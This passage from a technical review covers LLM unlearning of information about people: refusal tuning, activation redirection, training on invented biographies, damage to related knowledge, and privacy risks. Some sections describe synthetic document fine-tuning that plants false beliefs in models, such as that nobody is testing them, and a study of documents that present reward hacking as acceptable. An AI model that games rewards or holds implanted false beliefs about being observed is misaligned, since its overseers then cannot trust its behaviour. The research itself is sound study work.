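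That may be too strong for multiple choice. Llama3 initially gave the right letter a probability of 71%. If there are four options, a model that knows nothing gives it 25%, so the largest possible drop is 65% of the starting value. Multiple choice also shows the model the right answer, and recognising "Richard Bachman" in a list takes less knowledge than producing the name. Krishnan and colleagues similarly found that a model could confirm capitals it could no longer name. The spelled-out answers are better evidence because they have no 25% floor and the model doesn't see any options.

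Refusal tuning cut the probability of right answers about the targets by 58%, but it also cut the probability of right answers about other subjects by 48% (the second number in each cell). Most of the apparent forgetting is a tendency to refuse questions, which doesn't extend to multiple choice.

Ye and colleagues propose to change what the name leads to, whatever the format. Their method, Rank-One Concept Redirection (ROCR), takes a few sentences that mention Stephen King and averages the activations $k_f$ at the last token of his name, in one layer. It does the same for a substitute such as Donald Trump. It then edits one weight matrix so that $k_f$ produces

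$$v_r = v_f + (h_t - h_f)$$

where $v_f$ is the layer's original output for King, and $h_f$ and $h_t$ are the model's internal states for King and Trump. A constraint keeps the outputs for activations from 100,000 Wikipedia entries nearly unchanged. The edit takes seconds and needs no biography of King.

ROCR lowered the probability of right answers by 71% on direct questions and 60% on fill-in-the-blank questions, with drops of at most 8% on other subjects. The drops were only 24% on multiple choice and 29% on spelled-out answers. These are better results than the other methods achieved, but the effect still depends heavily on the form of the question. ROCR also creates a new problem, because the model answers questions about King with information about Trump.

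### Changing how the model learned the facts

None of these experiments controls the wording the model learned from. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) control it in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, using invented people. Their Eval-DU+ dataset has 862 facts about 100 people, mostly about family and work. For example, it words the same fact as "Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his father" and "The father of Reid Perry is Richard Perry". TOFU+ also rewords the questions and answers about TOFU's invented authors.

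The researchers fine-tuned models on the same facts in different arrangements, then used gradient ascent or a task vector to make them unlearn some of the facts. The task vector method trains a copy of the model heavily on the forget set and subtracts the resulting change in parameters from the original. The forget set contained either one or three wordings of each fact, all new to the model, and the researchers tested the model on other new wordings.

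To score a method, Wu and colleagues unlearn with increasing strength and plot the knowledge that should stay against the knowledge that should go, each as a share of its starting value. The area under the curve is 0.5 if both fade at the same rate, and it approaches 1 as unlearning becomes more selective. For Llama2-7B on Eval-DU+:

| How the model learned the facts | Ascent, 1 wording | Ascent, 3 wordings | Task vector, 1 wording | Task vector, 3 wordings |
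|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wording each | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Three wordings for facts to forget | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Three wordings for facts to keep | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Three wordings for all | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Paragraphs; forget single facts | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Paragraphs; forget whole people | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

A fact is harder to remove if the model learned it in several wordings. Facts about King, whose life appears in many versions, should therefore be harder to remove than facts about the woman with one Wikipedia article. But three wordings also mean three times as many exposures, and frequent facts were already known to be harder to remove. Wu and colleagues don't separate the two effects.

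Their check of the fine-tuned models better isolates the effect of wording. A Llama2-7B that had learned each fact in one wording gave the right word a probability of 0.95 in that wording and 0.47 in a new one. After training on three wordings, the probability in a new one was 0.68. So how well a model recalls a fact can depend heavily on the wording it learned from, which makes it plausible that unlearning depends on wording too.

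The paragraph results are the most relevant to biographies. When each paragraph combined everything about a person and the model had to forget only a few of those facts, gradient ascent removed the rest just as fast. Giving each fact its own sentence within the paragraph raised the score from 0.50 to 0.61. It may therefore not be possible to remove only a person's address if every text that mentions it also describes her career. Forgetting everything about a person was somewhat easier, but still harder than when the model had learned each fact separately.

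The study never tests unlearning with the original training text, so it can't show how much rewording weakens unlearning. It shows only that unlearning can work with reworded text.

### One hobby in five styles

*DUSK* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) does train on the original text. It uses GPT-4 to invent 120 professors and describe each in five styles: a career timeline, a magazine feature, an interview, a news report and a list. In the timeline, one professor "enjoys the art of Ikebana, which is his hobby", while in the feature he "finds solace" in it.

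The texts form five documents. Sixty professors appear in all five, in a different style each time. The other sixty appear in one document only, twelve to a document, in all five styles. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on everything, then made it forget one document. It should lose the twelve professors unique to that document and keep the sixty shared ones. Wording is the overlap with the original when the model continues a text from the forgotten document, and the next three columns are scores on questions:

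| Model | Wording | Facts only in the forgotten document | Shared facts | Facts only in the others | Privacy leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.64 | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 | −100 |
| Retrained | 0.35 | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.22 | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 | 86.1 |
| NPO | 0.41 | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 | −45.0 |
| NPO with training on the retain set | 0.30 | 27.1 | 54.4 | 51.1 | 33.0 |

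After gradient ascent, the model reproduced less of the wording than the retrained model did, yet it still scored 24.3 on facts that the retrained model had never seen. The forget set held the exact texts from which the model had learned those facts, so a mismatch of style can't be the reason, and using the original wording is not enough to remove the facts.

The results for the shared facts suggest the opposite. The forget set described each shared professor in one style, and the retain set held the other four versions. Gradient ascent still cut the score on these facts by about half, compared with two fifths for facts that the forgotten document didn't mention. Most of that drop is general damage, and some of it is by design, since Jeung and colleagues stopped each run only once the score in the fifth column had fallen below 70. The small remaining difference suggests that forgetting does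 spread from one style to another. *DUSK* counts this spread as a failure, but the method needs it to work for someone who wants to be forgotten.

The last column uses a membership inference attack, which tries to tell the forgotten document from unseen text. The score compares how well the attack works on the unlearned model with how well it works on the retrained model. A negative score means that the unlearned model still shows too much familiarity with the document, and a positive score means that it shows suspiciously little. None of the nine methods in the study came within five points of zero. So the poor results on RWKU's generated biographies aren't peculiar to generated text.

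### Rewriting the forget set

The most direct evidence that wording doesn't matter comes from *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). They damaged a forget set of biosecurity texts in one of three ways: they masked random tokens, had the target model rewrite each text without adding anything, or had a model rewrite it with a hidden statistical watermark. They then trained Zephyr-7B to forget the biosecurity knowledge using NPO or RMU, the latter of which pushes the model's internal activations on the forget set towards a random direction.

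All the damaged sets worked about as well as the original. Masking made little difference until it covered more than about 30% of the tokens, after which forgetting weakened noticeably. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that most of the words that drive forgetting survive a rewrite. These are presumably technical terms in biosecurity texts, and in a biography they would be the name and the answers. A rewrite that keeps "King", "Portland" and "*Carrie*" should therefore keep most of the effect.

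This result is hard to reconcile with the findings of Ye and colleagues. The biosecurity test is multiple choice, and both methods trained on prose, yet accuracy fell substantially. Training on prose can therefore lower accuracy even when the answers are letters. The difference may be that forgetting a whole subject requires less precision. A model confused about viruses in general will fail any question about them, whereas a model that should forget only King has to stay competent at everything related to him.

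*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) tests a different kind of method, which steers the model's activations while it answers, along directions computed from the forget set. Paraphrasing the forget set before computing the directions weakened the steering, but it still worked. Paraphrasing the questions changed nothing. The test used a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and the method doesn't train the model, so the result may not apply to gradient ascent.

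The studies agree better when the kinds of mismatch are considered separately. A paraphrase in the same kind of prose seems to do little or no harm. A change of task, from answering questions to filling in blanks or from writing a name to choosing a letter, does much more. The chatty tone of RWKU's biographies looks like the milder problem, though no one has compared training on chatty and encyclopedic versions of the same facts about a real person.

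### Would more paraphrases help?

An obvious remedy is to state each fact in many ways. A researcher could have the model write interviews, lists and news reports about King as well as biographies, and add questions and fill-in-the-blank prompts. This takes little effort. Varying the task should help most, because refusal tuning on questions carries over badly to fill-in-the-blank prompts. BiForget already includes some variety of this sort.

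The measured benefit of rewording alone is modest. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, using three new wordings instead of one raised the score for gradient ascent from 0.62 to 0.63 and for the task vector from 0.62 to 0.69. When the model had learned from paragraphs and had to forget whole people, the setting closest to a real request, gradient ascent went from 0.56 to 0.55 and the task vector from 0.57 to 0.59. On TOFU+, where the model had learned each fact in one wording, Llama2-7B scored 0.59 in every case.

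Paraphrases are more clearly useful for testing. *Unlearning That Lasts* asks each question in up to 15 wordings, then repeats them with three unrelated questions and answers before each one. A fact counts as forgotten only if every answer is wrong. On a set of little-known facts, this test raised measured accuracy after unlearning by up to 43%, so using a single wording makes methods look better than they are. But it also raised the original model's accuracy by 31%, because more attempts give a model more chances to be right. If a model guesses right 5% of the time and its guesses are independent, it will get at least one of 15 right 54% of the time. Without the retrained model's score on the same test, it is hard to tell whether correct answers come from leftover knowledge or lucky guesses.

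A list of paraphrases can't cover every way of reaching a fact. *OFMU* (2025) took models that had unlearned some of TOFU's authors and tested them with reworded questions, questions that take two or three steps, and questions in another language. NPO and a closely related method did worse on the last two. Translations could be added to the forget set, but nobody can write out every chain of reasoning that leads to the answer "Portland". Paraphrasing also can't add a fact that the model left out of its biographies or correct a date that it got wrong.

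Paraphrasing doesn't make the forgetting last, either. Sondej and colleagues built biosecurity and cybersecurity forget sets with three paraphrases per test question, then let an attacker fine-tune the unlearned model on related facts. Across their experiments, the drop in answer probability that remained after this attack was 4 to 40 times smaller for the best of five standard methods than for their own method, RepSelect. They attribute this to which directions in the model's activations each method changes. On Llama, the standard methods put 33–41% of the analysed part of their updates into the 50 directions along which the forget set's activations vary most, and the attacker's fine-tuning put 34% there. Those directions mostly carry common words and the subject's general vocabulary, which any paraphrase will share. RepSelect put about 6% there, because it damps these directions before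 each update.

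## What does training on invented biographies do to the model?

DPO on biographies, AltPO and CiPO all train the model to write something false. RWKU's results already suggested that this could damage the model's other knowledge. When Jin and colleagues trained all of LLaMA3's parameters, DPO on invented biographies cut the model's score on TriviaQA, a general knowledge quiz, from 53.5 to 25.8. Hardly any of the quiz questions are about the person to be forgotten, so the damage went well beyond facts related to that person. Gradient ascent removed exactly as much knowledge of the targets but left the TriviaQA score at 52.5.

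Jin and colleagues argue that DPO rewards the model for fabricating facts about the person, which makes it more likely to fabricate elsewhere. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, DPO also gave the lowest score of any method (31.5, down from 36.8).

Fabrication can't be the whole explanation, because NPO uses no invented text and still lowered TriviaQA to 41.2. The harm also depended on the training method and the model. With LoRA, DPO left TriviaQA at 55.5, but the score on the targets fell only from 79.6 to 69.5. On Phi-3, TriviaQA stayed at 15.1, which was already too low to fall much, while neighbouring facts dropped from 58.3 to 40.1.

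### Damage per unit of forgetting

*On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* compares seven methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, using RWKU's targets. Its main measure is the retain cost:

$$C_r = \frac{\Delta_r}{\Delta_f}$$

$\Delta_f$ is the drop in accuracy on questions about the targets, and $\Delta_r$ is the drop on questions the model should still answer. The paper describes the second group as unrelated knowledge, but the 11,379 questions in that group match RWKU's neighbour set in number and type, so $\Delta_r$ measures damage to knowledge closely related to the targets.

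Plain counterfactual tuning trains the model on invented biographies without explicitly training it to make the true ones less likely. On Llama-3, it lowered accuracy on the targets from 0.923 to 0.624, a drop of 0.299. Accuracy on the neighbours, which the model should have retained, fell further, from 0.921 to 0.532, a drop of 0.389. The retain cost, which is the neighbour drop divided by the target drop, is 1.30.

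The same ratio can be calculated from Jin and colleagues' scores for LLaMA3 with all parameters trained, which makes a useful check:

| Method | Llama-3, LoRA | Mistral, LoRA | LLaMA3, all parameters (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| NPO | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Refusal tuning | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| DPO towards refusals | 0.54 | 0.58 | – |
| AltPO | 0.61 | 0.71 | – |
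| DPO towards invented biographies | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Plain counterfactual tuning | 1.30 | 1.60 | – |

The Llama columns agree closely. The 2026 experiments trained only small LoRA adapters, attached to two of the weight matrices in the model's attention mechanism. Full training does nearly the same damage, so the adapters are unlikely to be the cause. The newer study reuses RWKU's data and code, though, so it isn't a fully independent replication. Both models are also small and date from 2024.

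The ratio of accuracy lost on the neighbours to the amount forgotten can mislead when methods forget different amounts. Suppose any training on a person immediately lowers accuracy on the neighbours by 0.2, and each unit of forgetting lowers it by another 0.3. A run that forgets 0.3 then has a ratio of 0.97, while a run of the same method that forgets 0.6 has a ratio of 0.63. Plain counterfactual tuning forgot the least of the seven methods on Llama-3, so its ratio of 1.30 may be inflated in this way. A method that forgets little can also have a low ratio. In RWKU, DPO with LoRA forgot little and had a ratio of about 0.50, roughly half its ratio with full training.

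The best evidence is therefore the pair of RWKU runs in which the model forgot the same amount, but DPO did three times as much damage to neighbouring facts as gradient ascent. Among the counterfactual methods, AltPO and plain counterfactual tuning left Llama-3 with almost the same accuracy on neighbouring facts (0.528 and 0.532), but AltPO made it forget more than twice as much. This is expected, since AltPO also lowers the probability of the true answer.

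### Born in Beijing and in London

The paper attributes much of the harm to contradictions between RWKU's separately invented biographies. It calls a conflict explicit when, for example, Stephen King is born in Beijing in one biography and in London in another. In an implicit conflict, no two statements contradict each other directly, but the statements can't all be true. For example, if one biography changes King's father and another changes his grandfather, the resulting family relationships may be impossible.

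Contradictory texts can pull the parameters in opposite directions. When a model trains on a word to which it gives probability $p$, the update raises that word's score in proportion to $1 - p$ and lowers every other word's score in proportion to its own probability. Two updates can then be compared by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. With made-up probabilities for the word after "Stephen King was born in", the updates from the Beijing biography and the London biography compare like this:

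| Stage of training | Portland | Beijing | London | Anything else | Similarity of the updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| Late | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.08 | −0.95 |

Early in training, the two biographies change the model in mostly the same way, because both make the true answer, "Portland", less likely. Their updates start to conflict only once that answer has almost no probability left. From then on, each update largely undoes the other, and the model keeps changing without learning anything new about King.

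The researchers looked for such opposition in Llama-3. For each target, they computed the gradient of the training loss on individual passages, then the cosine similarity of every pair of gradients. Fewer than 10% of pairs from true passages had a negative similarity, compared with nearly half of pairs from independently invented passages.

The comparison has a flaw, however. A new LoRA adapter has no effect on the model and its gradients are uninformative, so the researchers first warmed it up with 100 steps of training, apparently on invented passages. If so, the gradients from true passages may be similar partly because they all reverse what the adapter has just learned. The gradients from invented passages may differ more than they would have at the start, because the adapter has already learned some of what those passages have in common. Repeating the comparison after a warm-up on neutral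 text would show how much this matters.

The test also doesn't measure harm. The paper cites earlier research for the claim that conflicting gradients disturb the parameters more and cause the model to forget unrelated things, but it doesn't report how far the parameters moved in its own runs.

### One invented life in 500 passages

The researchers tested whether removing the contradictions helps by using the consistent biographies of RWKU+, in which all 500 passages about a person follow one false profile. The profile covers checkable details such as birth date, birthplace, education and family. With these passages, the average similarity between gradients rose to 0.694, and almost no pairs had negative similarity. Some of that rise may occur because 500 passages based on one short profile have to repeat the same details.

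The researchers then mixed consistent passages with the original contradictory ones in different proportions and ran plain counterfactual tuning on Llama-3. The retain costs below are calculated from the paper's scores, using the starting accuracies of 0.923 and 0.921:

| Share of consistent passages | Targets | Neighbouring facts | TriviaQA | Retain cost (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.488 | 0.572 | 0.475 | 0.80 |
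| 25% | 0.479 | 0.562 | 0.484 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.502 | 0.577 | 0.476 | 0.82 |
| 75% | 0.525 | 0.616 | 0.482 | 0.77 |
| 90% | 0.509 | 0.634 | 0.478 | 0.69 |
| 100% | 0.376 | 0.566 | 0.441 | 0.65 |

Removing every contradictory passage lowered the score on the targets from 0.488 to 0.376, while the score on neighbouring facts hardly changed. Removing only some of them did not improve forgetting. The paper concludes that even a small share of contradictory text is harmful.

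The calculated costs suggest a more gradual effect. At 90%, the model forgot no more than before but kept more of the neighbouring facts, so most of the improvement in retain cost had already happened. Going from 90% to 100% increased both forgetting and damage, including the lowest TriviaQA score in the table. Somewhat stronger training would have the same effect. Each row is a single run with the same random seed, so the size of the jump is uncertain.

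Contradictions explain only part of the damage, which is still more than twice that of gradient ascent when none are left. The first row uses the same method and kind of text as the earlier test of plain counterfactual tuning on Llama-3, so the results should match, but the damage is 0.80 in the first row and 1.30 in the earlier test. The training settings or the number of passages presumably differed. The gap between these two runs is over three times the reduction in damage from removing all the contradictions.

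The consistent passages may also work better because they contain fewer true facts. True facts can leak into an independently invented biography, and training on them works directly against forgetting. The false profile replaces the main true facts, and a text search filters out passages that deviate from it, so the procedure removes leaked truths along with contradictions. An easy way to separate the two effects would be to screen independently written biographies for true facts but leave their contradictions in. Neither explanation obviously accounts for why the last tenth of the text matters so much.

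Contradictions between the biographies can also be useful. Training on five hundred passages that all name Beijing teaches the model to answer Beijing, while training on biographies that name different towns leaves it with a spread of guesses similar to that of a model retrained without data about the person.

### Does the habit of inventing spread?

The paper's second concern is that a model trained to give false answers about King will also give false answers about other things. It calls this hallucination spillover and measures it with HaluEval, a collection of user questions with ChatGPT answers, in which people have labelled the fabricated ones. The scores below are the share of results free of fabrication:

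| Method | Llama-3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.708 | 0.819 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.657 | 0.772 |
| NPO | 0.662 | 0.795 |
| Refusal tuning | 0.851 | 0.764 |
| DPO towards refusals | 0.918 | 0.715 |
| AltPO | 0.454 | 0.566 |
| DPO towards invented biographies | 0.449 | 0.335 |
| Plain counterfactual tuning | 0.382 | 0.706 |

On Llama-3, all three methods that train on invented facts lowered the score by at least 0.25, and no other method lowered it by more than about 0.05. The difference was less clear on Mistral, where plain counterfactual tuning scored about the same as DPO towards refusals, which trains on no false statements.

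The paper also divides the drop on HaluEval by the drop on the targets and calls the result the hallucination cost. It reports 1.235 for plain counterfactual tuning on Llama-3, but its formula and figures give 0.326 / 0.299, or about 1.09. The corrected value is still the highest in the table.

HaluEval favours models that refuse to answer, since they can't fabricate anything, and the paper acknowledges that this probably explains the refusal methods' gains on Llama-3. The three counterfactual methods still look much worse on Llama-3 than gradient ascent and NPO, which are a fairer comparison. The meaning of the scores is unclear, because the paper doesn't explain how it gets a rate for the unlearned model from HaluEval's ready-made answers. If the model had to judge whether those answers were fabricated, a low score would mean that it had become worse at spotting fabrications, which is different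 from producing more of them.

The effect was milder on TriviaQA. Llama-3 scored 47.5 out of 100 after plain counterfactual tuning on the contradictory biographies, and RWKU reports 53.5 for the untouched model, so the tuned model had evidently not started inventing answers to everything.

### Teaching false facts on purpose

Another line of research trains models on false text to make them believe it. Safety researchers sometimes need a model to hold a false belief, for example that nobody is testing it, so they can see how it behaves. In their usual method, synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model writes thousands of articles, textbook passages and news reports as if the false claim were true, and the researchers then train the model under study on them.

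In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) examined how firmly such facts take hold. For each fact, they started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it is true, to keep the training documents consistent with one another. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 documents per fact, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The 24 facts ranged from plausible ones, such as a golfer turning down a contract in 2022, to absurd ones, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance.

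The model used most of the plausible facts in related tasks and estimates. It also mostly kept to them when a second model argued against them over four turns, or when the prompt warned that it had just been trained on something false. It usually gave up facts supplied only in a prompt when challenged in the same ways. Even after training, it held the absurd facts only weakly. It would use the false law of gravity in a physics problem but could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

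A false birthplace for King is plausible in this sense, since general facts about the world don't rule it out. Training on consistent biographies could therefore produce a model that keeps answering Beijing when a user who knows better objects. It would get a perfect score for forgetting Portland, but a retrained model would not insist on Beijing. The risk is probably greater for the woman with one Wikipedia article, because Slocum and colleagues expect obscure knowledge to be easier to override. RWKU+ uses a very different amount of text, though, at 500 passages per person, and nobody has run these tests of belief on a model trained that way.

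Biographies invented independently of one another seem less likely to give the model a firm belief. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier work in which models settled contradictions by how often a claim appeared or how trustworthy its source looked. If each biography names a different town, no town has an advantage. Whoever writes the forget set may therefore have to choose between consistent text, which seems to damage neighbouring facts less, and contradictory text, which leaves the model with a weaker belief in any one falsehood.

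A model may learn a statement well and still not act on it. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as compatible with good behaviour. According to the paper's subtitle, this did not protect the model from the wider misbehaviour that learning to reward hack can cause.

### Mistaking invented things for real ones

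The side effects of these documents are a test of spillover that doesn't depend on HaluEval. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, each on 10,000 documents about a single false fact. They then asked the copies whether various things were real or fictional, and compared the probabilities of the two words:

$$p(e) = \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{real}) + P(\text{fictional})}$$

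The questions covered 24 made-up things that could not have been in any model's training data, such as a mineral called orrenite, the philosopher Anselm Thrune and the engineer Nadia Kolvenrust. The average probability the model gave to these being real rose from 0.008 before training to 0.343 after. For famous fictions such as Hogwarts, it rose only from 0.002 to 0.063, and the trained models gave real things as high a probability as before. Scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

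This measurement compares only two possible next words, so a refusal can't distort it. However, it measures something narrower than fabrication. The models became more likely to accept an unfamiliar name as real, which doesn't prove that they would invent one. Still, an invented biography trains a model in a similar way whenever it mentions a novel or a spouse that doesn't exist.

*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a forum post, tests Llama-3 8B with a probe, a direction in the model's activations that separates true statements from false ones. Originally, true statements scored 0.90 on average and false ones 0.02, a gap of 0.88. Training on one of three absurd facts reduced the gap to 0.78, 0.73 or 0.67, depending on the fact, mainly because true statements scored lower. Training on travel bookings or ordinary assistant conversations did not change the gap.

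In a further control, training on mathematics problems narrowed the gap to 0.75, about as much as the false facts did. An unfamiliar kind of text can therefore have the same effect as a false one, at least on a test of only 40 statements. The post doesn't include a control with true documents in the same style as the false ones, which would settle whether the falsehood itself matters.

Plain counterfactual tuning might do some of its damage even if every word of the biographies were true, simply because they are plain documents. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, by a team at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, describes what happens when a finished chat model trains on such documents. Between 2% and 10% of answers from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, began normally and then trailed off into random text, as if the model had lost the ability to stop.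 Kimi K2.5 hardly ever did this. The team also found drops on tests of knowledge and of following instructions. The RWKU+ study has no run on true biographies to check whether they would cause some of the same damage.

The same team found the name "Sarah Chen" 439,000 times in its synthetic documents. It fixed this by listing overused names to avoid and putting random names into the prompts. Anyone generating invented biographies in bulk could do the same, because otherwise the model may learn one generic life story and apply it to everyone.

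### Can a method avoid the damage?

The three counterfactual methods in RWKU+ don't do equal harm, and a different design might do much less. CiPO, for example, includes a retain term and did no harm to the retained questions in its test with real people. Li, Chen and Ding repeated that test on a second model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B:

| Method | Forgotten questions | Retained questions | Retain cost (calculated) |
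|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.82 | 0.78 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| NPO | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| CiPO | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.08 |

Here CiPO, which trains on invented facts, does by far the least damage to the knowledge the model should keep, the reverse of the ranking in RWKU+. However, the comparison favors CiPO because its retain term appears to train on the same questions that later measure retention, so the score is weak evidence about facts outside that set. A retain term doesn't guarantee retention, since gradient difference also has one and kept only 0.28. Li, Chen and Ding don't report testing whether the model fabricates facts about other subjects.

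Two precautions used in synthetic document fine-tuning take less work. Slocum and colleagues put a marker in front of each false document and mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages, because without these steps the model brought up the implanted fact in answers to unrelated questions. Sutradhar and Roger trained a single model on documents about many false facts, with a tag in each document's prompt stating the fact. They also trained it on documents about true facts, and on ordinary questions paired with the original model's answers. That model gave the invented minerals and philosophers a 0.116 probability of being real, a third of the figure for models trained on a single false fact.

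The tag is of little use for unlearning, because the model has to forget King whatever the prompt contains. The ordinary text is more promising, because it would give RWKU's recipe the retain set that Jin and colleagues deliberately left out. It need not contain anything about the person or their surroundings. However, it might weaken the forgetting a little. The Apollo team sometimes left out both the tag and the web pages because it wanted the false facts to come up more often.

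The RWKU+ paper argues that methods based on invented facts have unavoidable overhead, because a language model must write and check the text. The consistency checks are extra work, but other methods also use model-written text, including the factual biographies for gradient ascent and the questions for refusal tuning. The training itself takes about 10 minutes per person for plain counterfactual tuning, 11 for AltPO and 30 for DPO towards invented biographies, compared with 8 for gradient ascent and 15 for NPO.

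## What can the generated text reveal, or falsely say, about people?

Generated biographies can harm the people they describe as well as the model. The simplest case is an invented biography that turns out to be partly true.

### True facts in an invented life

Suppose a model writes 20 invented biographies of Stephen King and five of them still place him in Maine. Plain counterfactual tuning teaches a model to reproduce its training text, including how often each detail occurs, so after enough training the model would put King in Maine about a quarter of the time. That may be far less often than before, so a test would show progress, but more training on the same 20 texts wouldn't reduce it further. With DPO, an opening shared by the invented biography and the one it is paired with cancels out, but if "Maine" appears only in the invented one, DPO makes it more likely at that point in the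 text.

A model can still reveal facts about a person after unlearning. In one answer printed by Jin and colleagues, after DPO, LLaMA3 gave Warren Buffett's birth year as 1920 instead of 1930 but still called him "a successful investor and entrepreneur". The question gave his birthday and Omaha but not his profession. The invented biographies may have kept his profession, or DPO may have failed to remove it.

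For RWKU+, *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* uses a text search to reject passages that stray from the fixed false profile, but the search can check only the details the profile lists. A passage could say King was born in Tucson, as the profile requires, and still describe a young teacher throwing away the opening pages of a novel about a bullied girl, as King really did with *Carrie*. A search for "Maine" would also miss "the state east of New Hampshire".

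Liu and colleagues compared answers with the truth instead, but their rule of keeping only those that score below 0.4 on ROUGE-L can go wrong in both directions. One true answer in TOFU is "The author's full name is Rajeev Majumdar and he was born in Dhaka, Bangladesh." Here is how the filter would treat two made-up replies:

| Reply | Words shared, in order | Score | Kept for training? | Gives away the birthplace? |
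|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, but he was born in Dhaka." | 5 of 14 | 0.36 | Yes | Yes |
| "The author's full name is Daniel Okafor and he was born in Lagos, Nigeria." | 10 of 14 | 0.71 | No | No |

The score would work even less well on a biography of 500 tokens, because a single true fact hardly changes the score of a text that long. A better check would search for each true fact separately, or use a language model to judge which true facts a reader could infer from the text. But for a private person, somebody would first have to compile those facts.

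### Relatives in the text

The two printed biographies of King name his parents, Donald and Nellie Ruth Pillsbury King, and his wife, Tabitha Spruce. One also describes his mother as an avid reader and writer, a claim more about her than about him.

Gradient ascent treats all these words alike. In "King has been married to author Tabitha Spruce since 1971", making "Tabitha" less likely after "married to author" helps the model forget whom King married. But training also makes "Spruce" less likely after "Tabitha", which could make the model worse at giving her name in text unrelated to him. This may cause some of the damage to neighbouring facts.

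It isn't always clear whom a fact belongs to. Jin and colleagues count the maiden name of Stephen King's mother among the things to forget, which is defensible. They also count the name of the author of *Lord of the Flies*, William Golding, because the question mentions that the novel influenced King. A model that had forgotten only King would therefore lose marks for answering correctly. Marriage is a harder case because it is a fact about two people. If King asks a company to make its model forget him, the model also loses part of the public biography of his wife, who is a novelist too. A private person's relatives might prefer to be forgotten as well, but none of the methods includes a step for asking them.

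One remedy is to train only on selected words. Gradient ascent then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_t m_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is the word at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is the text before it, and $m_t$ is 1 for words to suppress and 0 for all others. In the sentence about King's marriage, "Tabitha" and "1971" would get a 1 and "Spruce" a 0. The other words still provide context. The difficulty is deciding which words to mark, because "Tabitha" is the right choice only when the sentence is about King.

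Splitting the text into single facts, as Kim and colleagues do, makes that decision easier. Each fact becomes a question, and only the words of the answer count towards the loss. The forget set can still include relatives. The one for Donald Trump includes questions about the full names of his father and current wife and the number of his children. But deleting a question from a list is far easier than removing a relative from a biography. Name replacement also avoids much of the problem, because the predictions the model learns from still reflect what it knows about everyone else in the text.

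### A new file on the person

Jin and colleagues have the model write the forget set partly so that nobody has to hand over private text a second time. This is a real advantage for the woman with one Wikipedia article. She gives the company her name and perhaps a line to identify her, and if the company runs the model on its own machines, it doesn't have to send her information anywhere else. But the company ends up with a new document about her that she has neither written nor seen.

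A more thorough method makes that document more revealing. The CONFS prompt that Kim and colleagues use asks for "both widely known and less common details" about a person. For Jaime Vasquez, one of TOFU's invented authors, the resulting questions ask for his full date of birth, his father's profession, the country he lives in and whether he is an LGBTQ+ author. A file with the answers would be sensitive if Vasquez were real, and European law gives special protection to data about sexual orientation.

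Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method could reveal sensitive information, but they argue that it introduces nothing new because the model had already memorised it. This is only partly right, because CONFS puts in one list what someone would otherwise have to ask the model many questions to gather. The list also contains false claims about people, which are new information.

Using an outside model adds to the risk, because CONFS sends the target model's claims to GPT-4o before the consistency check removes the unstable ones. For a real person, OpenAI would receive the name, much of what the target model has memorized, and many claims later discarded as unreliable. A small open model does the job nearly as well, so there is little reason to send private people's details to another company. Even the names alone can be sensitive, because they identify people who asked to be forgotten.

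A generated biography could falsely accuse someone of a serious crime. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man, asked ChatGPT who he was, it replied that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this happened (Fortune, 2025). A model that tends to repeat this story could well include it in a "factual" biography of him. Including it would be useful for gradient ascent, because Holmen would want the story removed, but the company would then hold a document calling him a murderer.

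CONFS could have the opposite problem. Suppose the model makes the accusation once, and four of the five answers in the consistency check contradict it. The average contradiction would be about 0.8, above the cut-off of 0.7, so CONFS would drop the claim from the forget set and the model would continue to make it occasionally. The check treats an unstable claim as one the model hasn't memorised, but an accusation that appears in one answer out of five can still harm someone.

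Deleting the file after training limits the risk, but the company then has no data for checking whether the forgetting lasts through the next round of training. Keeping only the questions doesn't help much, because a question about what crime someone committed already implies that they committed one.

### False statements and the law

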